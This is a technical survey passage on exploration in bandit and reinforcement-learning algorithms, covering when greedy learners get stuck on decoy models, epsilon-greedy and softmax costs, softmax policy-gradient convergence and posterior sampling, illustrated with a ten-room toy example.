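The learner has a finite list of possible reward functions, each of which gives an average reward for every action. The true function, f*, is on the list. In every round, the learner finds the function that best fits its data by least squares and takes that function's best action.

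A suboptimal action a is self-identifiable if knowing its exact average reward would be enough to prove that it isn't the best action. Formally, a must be suboptimal under every function f on the list with f(a) = f*(a). The problem is self-identifiable if this is true of every suboptimal action. Otherwise, the list contains a decoy, which is a false function whose best action earns exactly what the function predicts, but less than the truly best action earns.

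A seller knows that demand at price p is either 10 − p or 4 − p/4, and can charge either 5 or 8.

| Price | Income if demand is 10 − p | Income if demand is 4 − p/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 13.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 |

Whether a greedy seller gets stuck can depend on which demand curve is true. Consider a seller who thinks demand is either 10 − p or 4 − p/4. If demand is really 10 − p, the best price is 5, but a seller who believes the other curve charges 8. That seller expects to earn 16 and does earn 16 on average, so they never discover the mistake and lose 9 per period. If demand is really 4 − p/4, the best price is 8, and a seller who mistakenly charges 5 expects 25 but earns 13.75 on average. Only the true curve predicts 13.75, so the seller switches to it.

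Slivkins and colleagues prove that the greedy learner's regret grows only logarithmically if the problem is self-identifiable. Once the learner has taken a suboptimal action often enough, any function that gets this action's reward wrong fits the data worse than f*, so the best-fitting function must agree with f* about that action. Self-identifiability then implies that the action isn't the best one under that function, so the learner stops taking it. With K actions, regret after t rounds is at most the number of initial trials plus a constant times (K/Γ)² log t, where Γ is the smallest nonzero difference between f* and any other function on the list at any action.

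If there is a decoy, a learner that starts with one trial of each action gets stuck with positive probability. This happens when two independent events make the decoy always fit best. The average for the decoy's best action stays close to its true value in every later round, and the first trial of every other action gives a result close to what the decoy predicts.

The theorem's lower bound on the probability of getting stuck can be extremely small, because it shrinks exponentially in K/Γ², where Γ is now measured from the decoy. With ten actions and a Γ of 0.1, K/Γ² is 1,000. The theorem therefore shows which problems can trap a greedy learner, but gives very little information about how often they do. A greedy learner also counts as failing on a problem if it fails for some initial data, and as succeeding only if it succeeds for all initial data.

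Self-identifiability makes a problem easy for almost any method, so a greedy learner that succeeds does so because of the problem it faces. Slivkins and colleagues show that in self-identifiable problems, regret grows more slowly than time for every algorithm that stops taking an action once the data have determined its reward and shown it to be suboptimal.

### Which problems have decoys

Two actions whose success rates are known to add up to 1 pass the test, because a learner that keeps taking B and finds a rate of 0.4 can work out that A's rate is 0.6. Most standard structures fail the test.

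A greedy learner can get stuck when rewards are linear. Suppose a web page has two switches, each set to +1 or −1, and earns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the settings. The true weights are 0.5 and 0.25, so the best page has both switches at +1 and earns 0.75. A learner who believes the weights are 0.125 and −0.125 sets the second switch to −1 and expects 0.25. The page does earn 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the learner has no reason to change its beliefs and earns 0.5 less than the best page every round. One page gives only one equation for two unknown weights, so the rank condition from the previous section fails too. Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost every linear problem of this kind has a decoy. With two switches, their proof doesn't cover weights that are nearly equal in size.

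They find the same for rewards that follow a polynomial curve. If a dial's reward peaks at 0.8 when the dial is set to 0.6, and falls by the square of the distance from that setting, then a curve of the same shape that peaks at 0.79 at a setting of 0.5 is a decoy. A learner stuck on that decoy loses 0.01 of reward per round. A curve that peaks at 0.71 at a setting of 0.3 is also a decoy, and a learner stuck on it loses 0.09 per round. We therefore can't tell from the existence of a decoy how much reward a learner could lose.

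The weaker assumption that similar actions have similar rewards allows even more decoys, because a result for one action gives little information about actions far from it.

Slivkins and colleagues extend the criterion to multi-step problems by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. A decoy is then a false model whose best policy produces exactly the observations the model predicts but isn't the best policy in reality. The ten-room agent's belief that the last room gives a reward of 0.5 is a decoy in this sense.

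### Varied contexts

In many applications, conditions outside the learner's control change from round to round. For example, a news site has different readers and articles every day. Researchers call these conditions the context, and a contextual bandit is a problem in which a new context arrives before each choice. In the linear version, each action has a list of features that changes with the context, and the action's average reward is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights.

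The web-page learner kept choosing the same page, so it kept getting the same equation. If the features on offer change every day, even a learner that always takes the best-looking option will choose many different combinations, which can supply the missing equations. Slivkins and colleagues show that the problem has no decoys if each action's features vary in every direction, independently of the other actions' features. Under any policy, some set of contexts then gives the learner enough independent equations to determine every weight. The variation can be tiny, although less variation generally means slower learning.

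Park and Shirani Faradonbeh (2022), in *Worst-case Performance of Greedy Policies in Bandits with Imperfect Context Observations*, analyse a case in which nature draws each action's features afresh from a normal distribution every round, and the learner sees only a noisy version of them. They prove that, with high probability, greedy regret grows no faster than a power of log T over T rounds, and in proportion to the number of actions. The argument has three steps:

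1. A greedy choice favours features that point in the direction of the current estimate. In all other directions the chosen features vary as much as random ones would, so information about every weight grows in proportion to the number of rounds, t.
2. The error in the estimated weights therefore shrinks like 1/√t. So does the chance of choosing the wrong action, because only near-ties can still fool the learner.
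3. When the learner does choose wrongly, it loses an amount that also shrinks like 1/√t. The expected loss in round t is then about 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T. The extra logarithmic factors come from allowing for unusually large observations.

Kannan and colleagues reach similar results from different assumptions in *A smoothed analysis of the greedy algorithm for the linear contextual bandit problem* (2018). They let an adversary choose the features but add random noise with standard deviation σ to them. For this kind of setting, Slivkins and colleagues give a regret bound of about √T/σ, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving σ doubles the bound.

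Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, in *Mostly exploration-free algorithms for contextual bandits* (2021), study two actions that each have their own weights. They assume covariate diversity, which means that the contexts on each side of any plane through the origin vary in every direction. Each action then looks best in some contexts and gets varied data from them. If near-ties between the actions are also rare enough, the greedy policy's regret grows like log T.

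Kim and Oh cover a wider range of distributions in *Local anti-concentration class* (2024). Their condition is, roughly, that the probability density of the features must not rise or fall too steeply around any point. Normal, uniform, exponential and Student's t distributions all satisfy it, and greedy regret is again at most a power of log T.

These conditions exclude some ordinary problems. Covariate diversity fails if the reward has a constant term, because a feature that always equals 1 doesn't vary. A learner could then estimate that one action is worse by a large fixed amount in every context, so it would never try that action.

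Slivkins and colleagues construct a similar case in which one action has a feature that no other action shares. The learner can't learn that feature's weight from the other actions, however varied they are, so it can avoid the action forever if its initial estimate of the weight is very low. They also find that decoys are common in contextual problems where the learner assumes only that similar contexts and actions have similar rewards. Variety seems to help most when a few numbers determine all the rewards.

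### When the policy decides which states occur

In a contextual problem, the next context does not depend on the learner's earlier actions, whereas in a sequential problem those actions help determine the next state. Slivkins and colleagues' theorem for the contextual case gives a bound on the greedy learner's regret that has the probability of the rarest context in its denominator. If a policy never reaches some state, the corresponding probability is zero, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

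The ten-room agent always starts at the entrance and always leaves. Starting it at a random position would help only if it landed in the last room. One step away from that room, it expects 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49 for going on and 0.60 for leaving, so it leaves.

A different kind of variation would help. Suppose the payment for leaving is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 each morning, and the agent sees it before starting. The agent expects to earn 0.40 from the full walk, so it walks on the 40% of days when leaving pays less than that. The first time it walks, it finds that the last room pays 1.0. This variation works because it comes from outside the agent and is large enough to make the neglected action sometimes look best.

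Many practical problems mix the two. A shop's customers vary from day to day, but the stock it has ordered limits how much it can sell them. If it sells out every day, it won't learn what a larger order would have earned, however much its customers vary.

### Many good actions

A greedy learner can also do well when it has so many good actions that wrongly giving up on some of them doesn't matter. Bayati and colleagues analyse this case in *Unreasonable effectiveness of greedy algorithms in multi-armed bandit with many arms* (2020). According to Slivkins and colleagues' summary, the greedy learner's regret grows more slowly than T if the number of actions is much larger than √T and their average rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution.

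When T is 10,000 rounds, √T is 100. With 200 actions whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about ten have a rate above 0.95. Even if each of these ten had an independent 50% chance of early failures that made the learner drop it, the learner would drop all ten only about 0.1% of the time. Trying every action once takes 200 rounds, or 2% of the total.

The learner probably won't find the best action, but it will find one nearly as good. This depends on the proportion of good actions rather than the total number. If only one of the 200 were any good, the learner would have a single chance to recognise it and could settle on any of the other 199. The ten-room building is like this, because the full walk is the only one of the agent's possible plans that earns more than leaving at once.

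### Does updating close the local gap?

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Parikh and colleagues define the local gap by visited states and claim that posterior-mean updating closes it. The two-action problem at the start of this section is a counterexample. It has only one state, which every policy visits, so the reachability gap is zero and the whole loss is local. Yet at least a quarter of the greedy learners lose 0.2 per round forever. Those learners use plain averages, but about 44% of Bayesian learners with uniform priors also never return to the better action after the same unlucky start.

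Visiting a state doesn't by itself teach a learner about every action available there. The learner does learn about all of them if it keeps trying each one, if the problem is self-identifiable, or if contexts vary enough to make each action look best from time to time. A posterior-mean policy doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

If we define the two gaps by state-action pairs instead, the claim is much safer. When there are finitely many pairs and their rewards don't change, the learner's estimates for the pairs it keeps visiting converge to the true values, and the local gap closes. But the claim is then true mostly by definition, because any loss that updating can't repair is counted in the reachability gap.

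Under this definition, the learner's own data can create a reachability gap. In the two-action problem, the learner is initially set to try both actions. After one failure of A and one success of B, it never takes A again, and 0.2 per round becomes unreachable.

Suppose 1,000 shops each run this learner separately. After two trials each, about 160 shops have permanently stopped trying A because of a single failure. A head office that pooled the same 2,000 trials would see about 600 successes for A and 400 for B, and could switch all 160 shops back to A without running another test.

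## Can random choice or a higher softmax temperature close the gap?

If a greedy learner sometimes chose at random, it would eventually reach everything that any policy can reach, so its whole loss would be local. But this could take billions of episodes.

### Epsilon-greedy and softmax

Let Q(x, a) be the learner's estimate of the total reward from taking action a in state x and making the best-looking choices after that. With A actions to choose from, an epsilon-greedy policy takes the best-looking one with probability 1 − ε + ε/A and each of the others with probability ε/A. A softmax policy takes action a with probability

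exp(Q(x, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(x, b)/τ),

where τ is the temperature and the sum runs over all the actions. (Language models use the same formula to sample their next word.) If there are two actions and their estimates differ by g, the worse-looking one has probability 1/(1 + e^(g/τ)). That is 27% when τ equals g and about 1 in 22,000 when τ is a tenth of g.

To reach an unvisited state, a learner often has to make several unlikely choices in a row. If it draws each choice independently, k choices of probability p all happen with probability p^k. Under both ε-greedy and softmax, an action that looks worse than another has a probability of at most one half. A sequence of k such actions therefore happens in at most one episode in 2^k, whatever the value of ε or τ.

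In the ten-room example, an agent that chooses uniformly between leaving and stepping forward reaches the last room on average once every 2^10 = 1,024 episodes. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 steps forward with probability 0.05 each time, so it gets there about once every 10 trillion episodes.

A softmax agent's chances depend on how bad each step looks. In the first nine decisions, stepping forward appears to lose only 0.01, because the agent can still leave from the next room. In the tenth, it expects 0.49 for going on and 0.60 for leaving, a gap of 0.11. At a temperature of 0.01, the chance of ten steps in a row is

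(1/(1 + e))^9 × 1/(1 + e^11) ≈ 1.2 in 10 billion.

At one episode a minute, the average wait is about 15,000 years.

The probabilities multiply because the agent makes a fresh draw at every step. If it drew "leave" or "go forward" once per episode and stuck to it, it would reach the last room half the time. This works here because the ten correct actions are all the same, so it wouldn't help in a maze where each turn is different.

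### What a higher temperature costs

Raising the temperature shortens the wait, but the agent also makes more mistakes, even after it has learned the reward in the last room. The last column below assumes that the agent keeps the same temperature after all its beliefs are correct.

| Temperature | Chance of reaching the last room | Average reward before the first visit | Average reward with correct beliefs |
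|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 8 billion | 0.596 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 13,000 | 0.592 | 0.896 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 3,300 | 0.591 | 0.807 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,100 | 0.590 | 0.588 |
| Uniform choice | 1 in 1,024 | 0.590 | 0.590 |

At a temperature of 1, an agent with complete knowledge of the building earns less than the mistaken greedy agent, which earns 0.60. The full walk is best, but it requires ten correct choices in a row, which the agent rarely makes.

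A temperature of 0.05 does well. The agent loses about 0.008 per episode while it waits, or roughly 108 in total, then recovers that in under 400 episodes. But 0.05 works only because it is large compared with the 0.01 that most steps appear to lose, and small compared with the 0.30 or more that the walk really gains. An agent that doesn't know the reward in the last room can't work this out in advance.

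Changing the temperature also can't make a long walk likely. In a building with thirty rooms, the full walk would still earn more than leaving (0.70 against 0.60). But the agent would complete it only about once in 113 billion episodes at a temperature of 0.05, and about once in a billion even with uniform choice.

Another option is to choose uniformly at first and become greedy after finding the reward. In the ten-room building, 1,024 episodes of uniform choice lose about 10 units of reward in total, which the agent regains within 34 episodes of discovering what the last room holds. But if the last room really had a reward of 0.5, the agent's record would look the same until it first visited that room, so it has to decide how long to keep trying without knowing whether there is anything to find.

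### The price of a fixed data-collecting policy

Some other fixed policy might seem likely to search better than uniform choice. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that none does in the worst case. Their learner picks a data-collecting policy before it knows anything about the environment, runs it, and then uses the data to choose a final policy. With S states, A actions and H decisions per episode, the number of episodes it needs is at least on the order of

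A^min(S−1, H) / w²,

where w is how far the final policy's value may fall short of the best. (Xiao and colleagues write ε for w, but here ε is already the rate of random choice.)

The proof uses an environment that works like a combination lock:

1. The states form a chain. In each one, a single correct action leads to the next state, and every other action leads to a dead end with no reward.
2. The correct action is whichever one the data-collecting policy takes least often, so its probability is at most 1/A. The policy therefore makes H correct choices in a row in at most one episode in A^H.
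3. There are two versions of the lock. Opening it gives a positive reward on average in one version and a negative reward in the other, and everything else is the same.
4. Until the policy has opened the lock, the two-worlds argument applies. The learner can't tell which version it faces, so any final policy is a bad choice in at least one of them.

If the reward for opening the lock differs by only a small amount w between the versions, the learner has to open it about 1/w² times to tell them apart. The exponent is the length of the longest possible lock. That length is limited by the length of an episode and by the number of states, because the lock needs a separate state for each correct choice and one more for the dead end.

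The ten-room example has ten states with a decision and one terminal state, so the exponential factor is 2^10 = 1,024, the same as the average wait under uniform choice. A bandit problem has only one decision per episode, so the exponent is 1 and the bound is only A/w². Choosing the data-collecting policy in advance therefore does little harm in bandits, as Xiao and colleagues point out. In problems with many steps, a learner can learn from a number of episodes that grows only polynomially if it adapts its choices to what it has seen, or if it can start from any state, which in the ten-room example would mean starting next to the last room.

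Starting from a good policy doesn't remove the need for an exponential amount of data. Xiao and colleagues show that this holds even if the data-collecting policy is already within 2w of the best value and the learner only has to get within w.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to an epsilon-greedy learner, whose greedy choices change as it learns. In the ten-room example this makes no difference, because those choices don't change before the first visit to the last room. But if there are smaller rewards along the way, the learner can improve its greedy policy in stages, so that it gets closer to the goal each time.

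### The myopic exploration gap

Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, measure how much such stages help. They call exploration myopic if it only perturbs the actions that currently look best, as epsilon-greedy and softmax do.

Let g be the current greedy policy and e the same policy with randomness added. For any better policy p, let c be the smallest number such that e visits every state-action pair at least 1/c times as often as p does, and at least 1/c times as often as g does, at each step of the episode. The myopic exploration gap is

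α = the largest value of (V(p) − V(g)) / √c over all better policies p.

The square root makes sense because 1/α², which equals c/(V(p) − V(g))², is roughly the number of episodes the learner may need to detect the difference V(p) − V(g). Detecting a difference of that size in noisy rewards takes about 1/(V(p) − V(g))² useful visits, and the learner waits up to about c episodes for each one.

Dann and colleagues prove that the learner follows a bad greedy policy for at most about H²d/α² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. α is the smallest gap among the bad policies, and d measures the problem's complexity. For a problem small enough to write out as a table, d is at most about the number of state-action pairs. They also construct problems in which an epsilon-greedy learner needs at least on the order of S/α² episodes, so the dependence on α can't be improved.

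In the ten-room example, the full walk is the only policy that beats leaving immediately, by 0.30. With ε = 0.1, c is about 10 trillion, so α is about 0.0000001.

Now suppose that the second, fourth, sixth and eighth rooms each contain a coin worth 0.03, which the agent doesn't know about. The two steps needed to fetch each coin carry a total penalty of 0.02, so the agent gains 0.01 per coin. It finds the first coin after about 400 episodes, because it needs only two random steps to get there. Its greedy policy then takes it to the second room before it leaves, so the next coin is again two random steps away. With the coins, the agent reaches the last room after about 2,500 episodes instead of 10 trillion.

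Dann and colleagues use a similar example, a grid in which a robot must make 13 correct moves to reach a goal. If the only reward is at the goal, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the route. If there is a trail of small rewards along the route, α depends instead on the distance between those rewards. But if the trail leads into the wrong corner, the robot learns to follow it there, and α is then as small as it was without a trail.

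Dann and colleagues also look at potential-based reward shaping, a popular way to speed up learning. The designer adds rewards for progress and subtracts them for moving back, so that every policy's total reward stays the same. In problems small enough to write out as a table, α depends on the rewards only through these totals, so shaping leaves it unchanged. Shaping still helps in practice, and in their example most of the exploration comes from overrating untried actions. A learner must find one path down a branching tree, and the shaped reward is +1 for the correct first turn and −1 for leaving the path later. If all the learner's estimates start at 0, each wrong turn is worse than estimated, so the learner tries another. The number of episodes needed then grows only in proportion to the length of the path. If the estimates start at −1, wrong turns are no worse than estimated, and the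 number of episodes grows exponentially.

In contextual bandits, which need no detours, α is at least √(ε/A) times the value lost, however long the episode is. With a well-chosen ε, epsilon-greedy regret there grows like T^(2/3) over T episodes. For problems in general, Dann and colleagues can guarantee only T^((H+1)/(H+2)). With ten decisions per episode (H = 10), that bound is T^(11/12), so halving the guaranteed average loss takes about 4,000 times as many episodes.

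### When a random walk is enough

Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, study a simpler method, in which the learner acts completely at random for a fixed time and then greedily. They find that the time a random walk takes to try every action in every state is polynomial in the size of the problem if the walk spends a reasonable share of its time in every state in the long run and no narrow bottleneck separates some states from the rest.

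Locally symmetric actions guarantee the fair share of time. Actions are locally symmetric if, for any two states, the actions that lead from one to the other match up one to one with equally likely actions that lead back. Most grid worlds have this property. The video game Pong roughly has it too if we describe each state by the ball's angle alone, which may explain why epsilon-greedy agents learn the game easily.

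Liu and Brunskill's standard example of failure is a chain in which one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Two variants of the ten-room building show how much being sent back to the start matters. In both, the agent can't leave and chooses at random between "forward" and "back".

| Effect of "back" | Average steps to the end, 10 rooms | Average steps to the end, 30 rooms |
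|---|---|---|
| Return to the previous room | 110 | 930 |
| Return to the entrance | 2,046 | 2.1 billion |

In both variants, an agent that knew the way could reach the end in ten steps, or thirty in the longer building. In the harder variant, however, a single mistake undoes all the agent's progress. Liu and Brunskill compare this to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that has been very hard for epsilon-greedy agents and in which a player who dies goes back to the starting point.

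### One temperature for every action

Even in a bandit problem, where no detour is needed, it's difficult to set the temperature well. A fixed temperature makes the learner choose worse actions at a steady rate forever, so regret grows linearly. The usual answer is to lower it over time, but Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, show how this can go wrong. ("Boltzmann exploration" is another name for softmax choice, here applied to the average reward of each action so far.)

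Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one gives 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. The learner tries each once, and the risky one gives 0. If β is one divided by the temperature, the chance of trying the risky action again in a given round is 1/(1 + e^(β/2)).

If β in round t is 3 log t, this chance is 1/(1 + t^1.5). The sum of these chances over all future rounds is finite, and about 29% of such learners never try the risky action again. If β is log t, the chance is 1/(1 + √t), the sum is infinite, and every learner eventually tries the risky action again. But these learners are then slow to use what they learn. Even if a learner's estimates were exactly right and differed by 0.1, it would choose the safe action about 20% of the time in round one million.

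Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that a softmax learner can fail by cooling either too quickly or too slowly. If the inverse temperature β exceeds 2 log t from the first round, regret grows linearly in some problems. If the average rewards of two actions differ by Δ, β has to grow at least about as fast as log(tΔ²)/Δ, or the learner will choose the worse action too often even when it knows both averages exactly. When Δ is small, the learner therefore has to cool quickly in the long run but slowly at the start.

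Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues offer two repairs. In the first, the learner holds β at 1 for about 16eK(log T)/Δ² rounds, where K is the number of actions and T the total number of rounds, and then cools sharply. With two actions, a Δ of 0.1 and a million rounds, the first stage lasts about 120,000 rounds. The learner would have to know Δ in advance, which it usually doesn't. This schedule never raises the temperature, although they call it non-monotone. Their theorems therefore rule out schedules that cool too slowly, or too fast from the start, but not every schedule that never raises the temperature.

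The other repair gives each action its own temperature. Softmax choice is equivalent to adding random noise of the same scale to every action's estimate and picking the highest total. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead multiply each action's noise by C/√N, where C is a constant and N is the number of times that action has been tried. After 10,000 trials of one action and 4 of another, the multipliers are C/100 and C/2, so the less-tried action gets fifty times as much noise. Regret then grows at most in proportion to (log T)²/Δ per action, and the method doesn't require Δ or T as inputs.

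This method works because the randomness now depends on what the learner doesn't know. But counting how often each action has been tried isn't enough for a long detour. An agent that had often stepped into the first of the ten rooms would add little noise to that choice, even if it had never seen the last room.

### Softmax policy gradient

Many modern systems use softmax policies without estimating the value of each action. In the simplest version, a policy-gradient learner keeps a weight for each action and takes action a with probability π_a, proportional to the exponential of its weight. After a reward R, it raises the weight of the action it took by η(1 − π_a)R and lowers the weight of every other action b by ηπ_bR, where η is the learning rate. The learner has no temperature setting, and its policy becomes nearly greedy as the weights move apart.

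When this learner is almost certain to take action a, its weights hardly move because the factor 1 − π_a is close to zero. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) shows that with a small enough learning rate, an action's probability can't fall faster than about 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite, so the learner never permanently stops trying an action. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves that the learner converges to the best action with probability one at any constant learning rate, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this to bandits whose actions share features.

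Convergence can still take a very long time. An action chosen with probability 1/t in round t is tried about seven times between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. The experiments in *Small steps no more* used four actions and a million rounds. All ten runs succeeded at learning rates of 1 and 10, but one run was still stuck near a worse action at a learning rate of 100, and three were at 1,000.

In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) uses a continuous-time approximation to show one way policy gradient can settle on the wrong action. One action is best, another is worse by a small Δ, and many others are much worse. As the learner abandons the bad actions, the weights of the two good ones rise. Unless the learning rate is about Δ² or smaller, chance differences between these two weights grow faster than the learner can tell which action is better,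 and it settles on one of them more or less at random. Expected regret over n rounds is then proportional to nΔ.

This is compatible with eventual convergence, because Lattimore's result requires the number of actions to grow with the logarithm of n. For a fixed number of actions, the linear loss must end at some point, but it can last for a time exponential in that number.

Smaller learning rates avoid the problem but make learning slower. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore proves that regret grows only polylogarithmically in ordinary discrete rounds if η is at most Δ²/(120D log(nK)), where D is the largest difference between the best action and any other. With ten actions, a million rounds, Δ = 0.1 and D = 1, that limit is about 0.000005. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so larger rates may often work, though choosing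 one safely again requires knowing Δ.

### Slow learning with perfect information

All of these results are about bandits. In problems with many steps, softmax policy gradient can be extremely slow even when the learner has nothing left to find out. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, give the learner exact gradients, which means that each update uses the true rewards and transition probabilities. It starts with a uniform policy, and episodes start in every state equally often. They nevertheless construct a problem with at most three actions per state in which the number of updates is at least about

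(1/η) × S^(2^(c/(1−γ))),

where c is a constant and γ, the discount factor, sets how much future rewards count. The important states form a chain, and the time each one takes to learn is at least about the 1.5th power of the time taken by the state two places before it.

A mild form of this occurs in the ten rooms. Suppose the agent knows that the last room pays 1.0 but starts with a policy that tosses a coin at every decision. At the entrance, leaving earns 0.600, while stepping forward and then tossing coins earns 0.581, so the exact gradient pushes the agent towards leaving. It does so at each of the first five decisions and favours going on from the sixth onwards. The early decisions can't improve until the later ones have, and by then the agent may rarely step forward.

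When an action has a small probability, the learner is slow to raise it because the update shrinks with that probability. For example, if one action in a single decision is better by 0.3 but has a probability of one in a thousand, a learner with exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1 needs about 17,000 updates to raise that probability to one half.

This failure looks like a failure to explore, since in both cases the agent keeps leaving at the entrance. We can tell them apart by giving the learner the missing facts. If the greedy ten-room agent is told the last room's reward, it goes from 0.60 to 0.90 in the next episode. Li and colleagues' learner already has all the facts, so more data won't help, and it needs a different update rule.

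One such rule is the natural policy gradient, which rescales the updates so that they don't fade as an action becomes rare. With exact gradients, the number of updates it needs doesn't depend on the number of states. But if the learner has to estimate the gradient from its own actions, the rescaling also removes the slowdown that kept it trying other actions. Mei and colleagues found in 2021 that such a learner can commit too early and has a positive probability of taking one action, possibly a worse one, forever.

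## Does posterior sampling explore enough?

Epsilon-greedy and softmax learners make a new random draw for every action, so they complete a long detour only if many draws in a row happen to favor it. A posterior-sampling learner draws a whole model of its environment from its current beliefs and acts as if that model were true. A single draw can therefore lead it through all ten rooms, if its beliefs make a suitable model likely enough and it keeps using that model along the way.

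### The algorithm

Malcolm Strens proposed posterior sampling for multi-step problems in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (2000), mainly as a heuristic. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, later proved a bound on its regret. The learner starts with a prior over complete models, each of which gives the rewards and transition probabilities for every state-action pair. It then repeats four steps:

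1. Draw one model at random from the current beliefs.
2. Work out the best policy for that model.
3. Follow this policy until the episode ends.
4. Update the beliefs with everything observed along the way.

The learner therefore uses each policy with the probability that, according to its beliefs, the policy is the best one.

In a bandit problem, a model consists only of an average reward for each action. In the two-action problem, a greedy learner with uniform priors that has seen A fail once and B succeed once may never try A again. A posterior-sampling learner with the same priors and results draws a success rate for each action and chooses the action with the higher draw, which is A with probability 1/6. That probability changes as more results come in, but it never falls to zero.

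### A guarantee on average

For problems with rewards between 0 and 1, Osband and colleagues show that expected regret after T decisions is at most of the order of

τS√(AT log(SAT)),

where τ is the number of decisions per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling T halves the guaranteed average loss. For epsilon-greedy learners with ten decisions per episode, the general bound of Dann and colleagues needs about 4,000 times as many episodes for the same improvement.

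The proof compares the true model with the drawn one:

1. The learner's beliefs describe the true model, and it draws its own model from those same beliefs. Given the record so far, the two models therefore have the same distribution.
2. The value of the best policy is then the same, on average, in the true model as in the drawn one.
3. The expected regret of an episode therefore equals the average amount by which the drawn model overrates the policy the learner follows.
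4. The drawn model can overrate this policy only through errors about pairs that the policy visits. The visits provide data on those pairs, and the errors shrink.

On average, a posterior-sampling learner can't keep losing reward without getting data on the errors that cause the loss, but a greedy learner can. The ten-room agent expects 0.60 and earns 0.60, so its model doesn't overestimate the policy's reward, yet the agent still loses 0.30 per episode.

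In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2017) improve the bound by a factor of √S and conjecture that a factor of √τ can also be removed.

The bound is on Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over environments drawn from the learner's own prior as well as over the randomness of a single run. A learner may do terribly in an environment that has a one-in-a-million probability under its prior, since that environment hardly affects the average. The proof also requires every episode to start afresh, so that no mistake is permanent.

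### How wide the belief has to be

Suppose the ten-room agent's belief about the last room's reward is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation s. The agent makes the full walk exactly when the reward it draws exceeds 0.70, because only then is the full walk the best plan in the drawn model.

| Standard deviation s | Draw needed | Chance of walking per episode | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
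| 0.1 | 2 standard deviations above the mean | 2.3% | 44 episodes |
| 0.05 | 4 standard deviations above | 0.003% | 32,000 episodes |
| 0.02 | 10 standard deviations above | practically zero | about 10²³ episodes |

At one episode a minute, the waits are 44 minutes, 22 days and far longer than the age of the universe. The average belief is 0.5 in every row, so a greedy agent would never walk in any of the three cases. An agent that chose actions uniformly at random would reach the room once in 1,024 episodes, which is slower than posterior sampling with s = 0.1 but much faster than with s = 0.05.

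Posterior sampling also loses little reward before the agent first walks to the last room. On days when it doesn't walk, the agent leaves at once and earns 0.60, as the greedy agent does. If the last room's reward were really 0.5, a single walk would lose 0.20 and reveal that reward, whereas the uniform agent loses about 10 before it reaches the room.

Real rewards are noisy, so one visit may not change the agent's preference. If its initial belief carries the weight of 25 observations, it needs 17 visits before its estimate passes 0.70, which takes about 1,700 episodes if the chance of a visit is fixed at 1% per episode. A posterior-sampling agent with s = 0.1 takes about 180 episodes, because each good result makes the next walk more likely. Its chance of walking rises from 2.3% to 10% after five visits and to 25% after ten.

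We can also calculate how much the Bayesian guarantee helps here. If the last rooms of many buildings really do follow the belief with s = 0.1, and one visit again reveals the reward, the walk is worthwhile in about 2.3% of buildings, usually by a small margin. A greedy agent therefore loses only 0.00085 per episode on average. A posterior-sampling agent loses about 0.24 in total, almost all of it on the first walk, which reveals the room's reward. It overtakes the greedy agent after about 280 episodes.

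The building in the example is unusual for that collection, because a reward of 1.0 is five standard deviations above the mean. Under the belief, the chance of a reward that high is one in 3.5 million. The agent still finds the reward in 44 episodes, because any draw above 0.70 sends it to the room, even one that isn't close to 1.0.

### How long to keep a draw

The figures above assume that the agent draws once per episode. If it draws again on the way, each new draw has to favour going on. The requirement becomes slightly weaker as the agent gets closer, since fewer steps remain. At the entrance the draw must exceed 0.70, and one step from the last room it must exceed 0.61. For s = 0.1:

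| When the agent draws | Average wait for the first full walk |
|---|---|
| Once per episode | 44 episodes |
| At the entrance and again after five steps | 660 episodes |
| Every two steps | 2.4 million episodes |
| At every step | 2 trillion episodes |

The beliefs are the same in all four rows, and they are updated correctly. An agent that redraws at every step turns posterior sampling back into a series of separate random choices, whose probabilities multiply as they do under softmax.

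*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) makes the same point with a chain of L states. The last state gives a reward of either +1 or −1, which the learner considers equally likely. Each step along the chain carries a tiny penalty, and the learner can leave at any time without one. Posterior sampling with one draw per episode reaches the end in two episodes on average. If the learner instead chooses each action with the probability that it is optimal, it continues with probability one half at every state, and the expected number of episodes needed to reach the end grows at least in proportion to 2^L.

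Walking a few steps and then dropping out can't be optimal in either version of the chain. If the reward at the end is +1, the learner should walk all the way, and if it is −1, the learner should not start. But in a long chain, a learner that draws a new posterior sample at every step starts walking and then drops out in almost half of its episodes.

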